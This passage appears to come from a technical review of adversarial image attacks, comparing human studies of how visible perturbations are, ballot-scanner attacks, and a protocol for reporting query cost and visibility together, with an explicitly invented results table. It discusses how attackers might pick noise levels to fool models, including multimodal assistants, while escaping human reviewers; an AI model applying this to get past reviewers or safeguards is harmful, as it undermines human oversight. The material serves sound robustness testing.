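| Mixed photographs | Label one image at a time | – | 27.4% | 42% | 6.9% at 8/255, 2% at 16/255 |
| Faces | Choose from a pair | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% | Not tested |

An ε of 8/255 is therefore no guarantee that noise is invisible. It is not clearly visible in every case either.

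### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from how willing people were to answer "perturbed". Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues rarely flagged a clean image, so they probably also let through perturbed images that looked only slightly suspicious. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell the images apart, which it measures as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of perturbed images flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of clean images flagged)

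where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart at all. The published averages give 0.88 at 8/255 and 1.85 at 16/255. In the standard model, a viewer with the same ability but no such caution would spot about 67% and 82% of the perturbed images, and would wrongly flag 33% and 18% of the clean ones. The noise was thus considerably more visible than the detection rates of 27.4% and 42% suggest.

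In the bird survey, four in five images were perturbed, so someone who answered "perturbed" at that rate without looking would have scored 80% at every noise level. Participants cannot have done this, because they almost always missed noise of 1/255. They probably flagged clean images no more often than these barely altered ones, so the high score at 8/255 mostly reflects real detection.

The face study has the opposite problem. At 4/255, volunteers were correct 35% of the time, which Xu and colleagues call chance performance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so "both images are the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so every time would have scored zero. If most volunteers answered "the same" whenever they saw no difference, 35% would mean that they saw the noise in about a third of the pairs. Counting how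 often they picked the wrong image would show whether they were guessing.

The noise in that study may also have been much weaker than its limit. For one of their two methods at 4/255, Xu and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 59.95 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about a quarter of a grey level. The limit allows four. If the figure is right and applies to the survey portraits, it would be enough to explain why people missed the noise.

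Seeing examples beforehand probably helped the participants who viewed the bird images. Göpfert and colleagues remark that people quickly learn to recognise the patterns typical of a given network. Each bird also appeared in five versions, so participants could compare a noisy copy with a cleaner one they remembered. The smooth sky or water behind many of the birds may also have helped, because noise stands out against it. Resolution could make noise easier or harder to see. A 224 by 224 image and its noise both look coarse when enlarged on a screen, whereas the grain in a high-resolution portrait may be too fine to see.

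No study varied these factors one at a time. The effect of the attack method is better established, because Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at the same ε of 16/255. Ten people saw ten images from each attack and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They had been told that half of the 40 images were clean, although all of them were adversarial. The average had to be 50%, so the results rank the attacks without showing how many images people would spot in ordinary use. The table compares the rankings with the average L2 distortion in the main experiments, converted to grey levels per value:

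| Attack | Average distortion | Images chosen as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

AnyAttack's noise was slightly smaller than SSA-CWA's, but people picked it out far more often. M-Attack-V2 had about a fifth more distortion than M-Attack and looked no worse, though ten participants could have missed a small difference. More computation did not make the noise less visible. SSA-CWA took 546 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 22 for M-Attack.

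Smooth noise can be hard to see even at a fairly high limit. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people rated how altered each image looked, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Images from SimBA-DCT, the version of SimBA that adds smooth wave patterns, scored about the same as the originals. Because SimBA can stop early, many of its perturbations may have been well below the limit. One group of respondents gave higher scores to every image, including the unaltered ones, so false alarm rates differ between groups of viewers.

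### Robust models and ballot papers

Attacks on robust models need more distortion, and Göpfert and colleagues observe that this leaves visible artefacts. However, they tested an ordinary network and required 99% confidence in the wrong class, which also adds noise, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about robust models.

Redgrave and Czajka supply better evidence, because they attacked classifiers trained on the same bird dataset they used in their survey. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.15% after an attack at an ε of 1/255, where people almost never notice the noise. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 53.2% in one version, but of the images that version classified correctly, 66% withstood the attack at 2/255, 39% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255. If the noise looks similar to the noise in the survey, fooling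 this model on about 40% of those images would require perturbations that most people would spot.

People can also set noise limits directly. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. An attacker who controls the printer could add noise to the empty bubbles, but voters would see it if it were too strong. A panel of six US election security experts examined printed examples and chose, by majority vote, the strongest noise they considered imperceptible. The limits were 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), and one pixel for L0.

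These limits are far from equivalent. A bubble image has 2,000 values, and changing all of them by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 125. Noise within the L∞ limit can therefore have an L1 norm six times the L1 limit of 20. Some of the difference is due to the coarse choice of settings, since the next L1 value after 20 was 200. The rest is presumably due to how the noise looks, because an L1 attack concentrates its changes in fewer pixels.

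*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, classed noise of up to 8/255 as imperceptible and 16/255 as noticeable. The panel's limit may be higher because printing can blur or wash out faint grey marks, or because the judges were different. A majority vote of six people cannot show what share of voters would notice the noise.

### Reporting cost and visibility together

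A tester can measure the search and the noise in a single experiment:

1. Keep only the images that the model classifies correctly, and group them by the confidence it originally reported. Where confidence is close to 100%, use the logit gap to form the groups.
2. Fix the access level, the goal and the starting point, and run the same search on every group.
3. Choose at least two values of ε and two query limits in advance. Include any work on substitute models in the cost.
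4. For each image, record the number of queries at which the search first succeeds within each ε, and the smallest distortion it has found at each query limit. If the queries run out first, record the search as unfinished.
5. Report success as a share of all the images attacked. When calculating the median number of queries, place unfinished searches above every finished one. If more than half are unfinished, the median is "above the limit".
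6. Save the successful images and calculate SSIM or LPIPS, stating the settings.
7. Show people a random sample from each group, mixed with clean images, and report how often they flag each kind.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human studies of adversarial images, offers a model for the last step. Each participant rates 106 real and adversarial images on a five-point scale from unmodified to modified. Six of these are attention checks, such as images with distortions so severe that any careful participant would notice them.

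Attack success and visible noise must be measured on the same version of the image. Kamal and colleagues fooled one ballot classifier on every image with an L∞ attack at 16/255. After they printed and scanned the same kind of images and removed the printing noise, the classifier got all of them right.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A tester runs a label-only search on 1,000 images from each of two confidence groups and saves each image twice, once when its distortion first falls to 16/255 and again when it first falls to 4/255. Reviewers flag 60% of the successful images saved at 16/255, 10% of those saved at 4/255 and 5% of clean images. The last column is the share of all attacked images that fool the model and escape the reviewers.

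| Confidence | ε | Query limit | Fooled | Unfinished | Median queries, successes only | Fooled and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90% | 16/255 | 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 250 | 32% |
| 60–90% | 16/255 | 10,000 | 90% | 10% | 300 | 36% |
| 60–90% | 4/255 | 1,000 | 30% | 70% | 600 | 27% |
| 60–90% | 4/255 | 10,000 | 80% | 20% | 1,500 | 72% |
| Above 99% | 16/255 | 1,000 | 88% | 12% | 300 | 35% |
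| Above 99% | 16/255 | 10,000 | 96% | 4% | 330 | 38% |
| Above 99% | 4/255 | 1,000 | 14% | 86% | 450 | 13% |
| Above 99% | 4/255 | 10,000 | 20% | 80% | 600 | 18% |

After 10,000 queries, the median distortion over all images is 3 grey levels in the less confident group and 7 in the more confident one.

Confidently classified images take more queries to attack, but leaving out failed searches makes them look easier. At 4/255 with a limit of 10,000 queries, successful attacks took a median of 600 queries on the confident images and 1,500 on the others. However, 80% of the searches on confident images failed. When failed searches are included, the median is above 10,000 queries for the confident images and between 1,500 and 10,000 for the others.

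Reporting only one ε can be just as misleading. At 16/255, the search fools slightly more of the confident images than of the less confident ones at either query limit, so a tester who tried only that ε would conclude that confidence offers no protection. At 4/255 with 10,000 queries, however, it fools four times as many of the less confident images. This reversal could occur if the less confident group contained many images very close to the decision boundary and a few unusually far from it.

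The table also shows that the tradeoff between queries and noise differs between the two groups, as expected given that some real images need many more queries than others. In the less confident group, 1,000 queries fool 80% of images at 16/255, and 10,000 queries fool the same share at 4/255. In the confident group, 1,000 queries fool 88% of images at 16/255, but 10,000 queries fool only 20% at 4/255.

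### When visibility matters and when queries do

Visibility matters most when a person sees the image before it has any effect, such as a voter looking at a ballot or a moderator reviewing an upload. The attacker then needs images that fool the model without raising the person's suspicion. In the invented example, an attacker with 10,000 queries should choose 4/255 for the less confident images and 16/255 for the confident ones. An attacker with only 1,000 queries should choose 16/255 for both.

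The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that real attackers face a similar choice. Against GPT-6 Astra, raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the success rate of M-Attack-V2 from 44% to 68%. If people spot successful and failed attacks equally often, the share of attacks that succeed unnoticed rises from 32% to 39%. Against Grok 4.7, the same increase in ε raised the success rate only from 98% to 100%, so the share that succeed unnoticed falls from 71% to 58%.

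Detection rates from these studies probably overstate the protection a human reviewer provides. Participants knew that many of the images were perturbed and were looking for noise, whereas a moderator may be looking for something else. False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. A reviewer who performed as well as Zhao's participants did at 16/255 would flag 42% of perturbed images and 2% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the reviewer would flag about 20 clean images per 1,000 and catch the adversarial one less than half the time, so only about 2% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

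If software acts on the image and nobody looks at it, the attacker can use as much noise as the task allows. The number of queries then becomes the main obstacle, especially if the service charges for each query, limits the rate or blocks accounts that send many similar images. Tests of such a system should report success at a large ε as well as at 4/255 or 8/255, because testing only at small values would overstate the number of queries a real attacker needs.

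An operator who reviews the queries sees much more than the final image. A label-only search can send hundreds of closely related candidates, starting with conspicuous ones, before it finds a faint perturbation.
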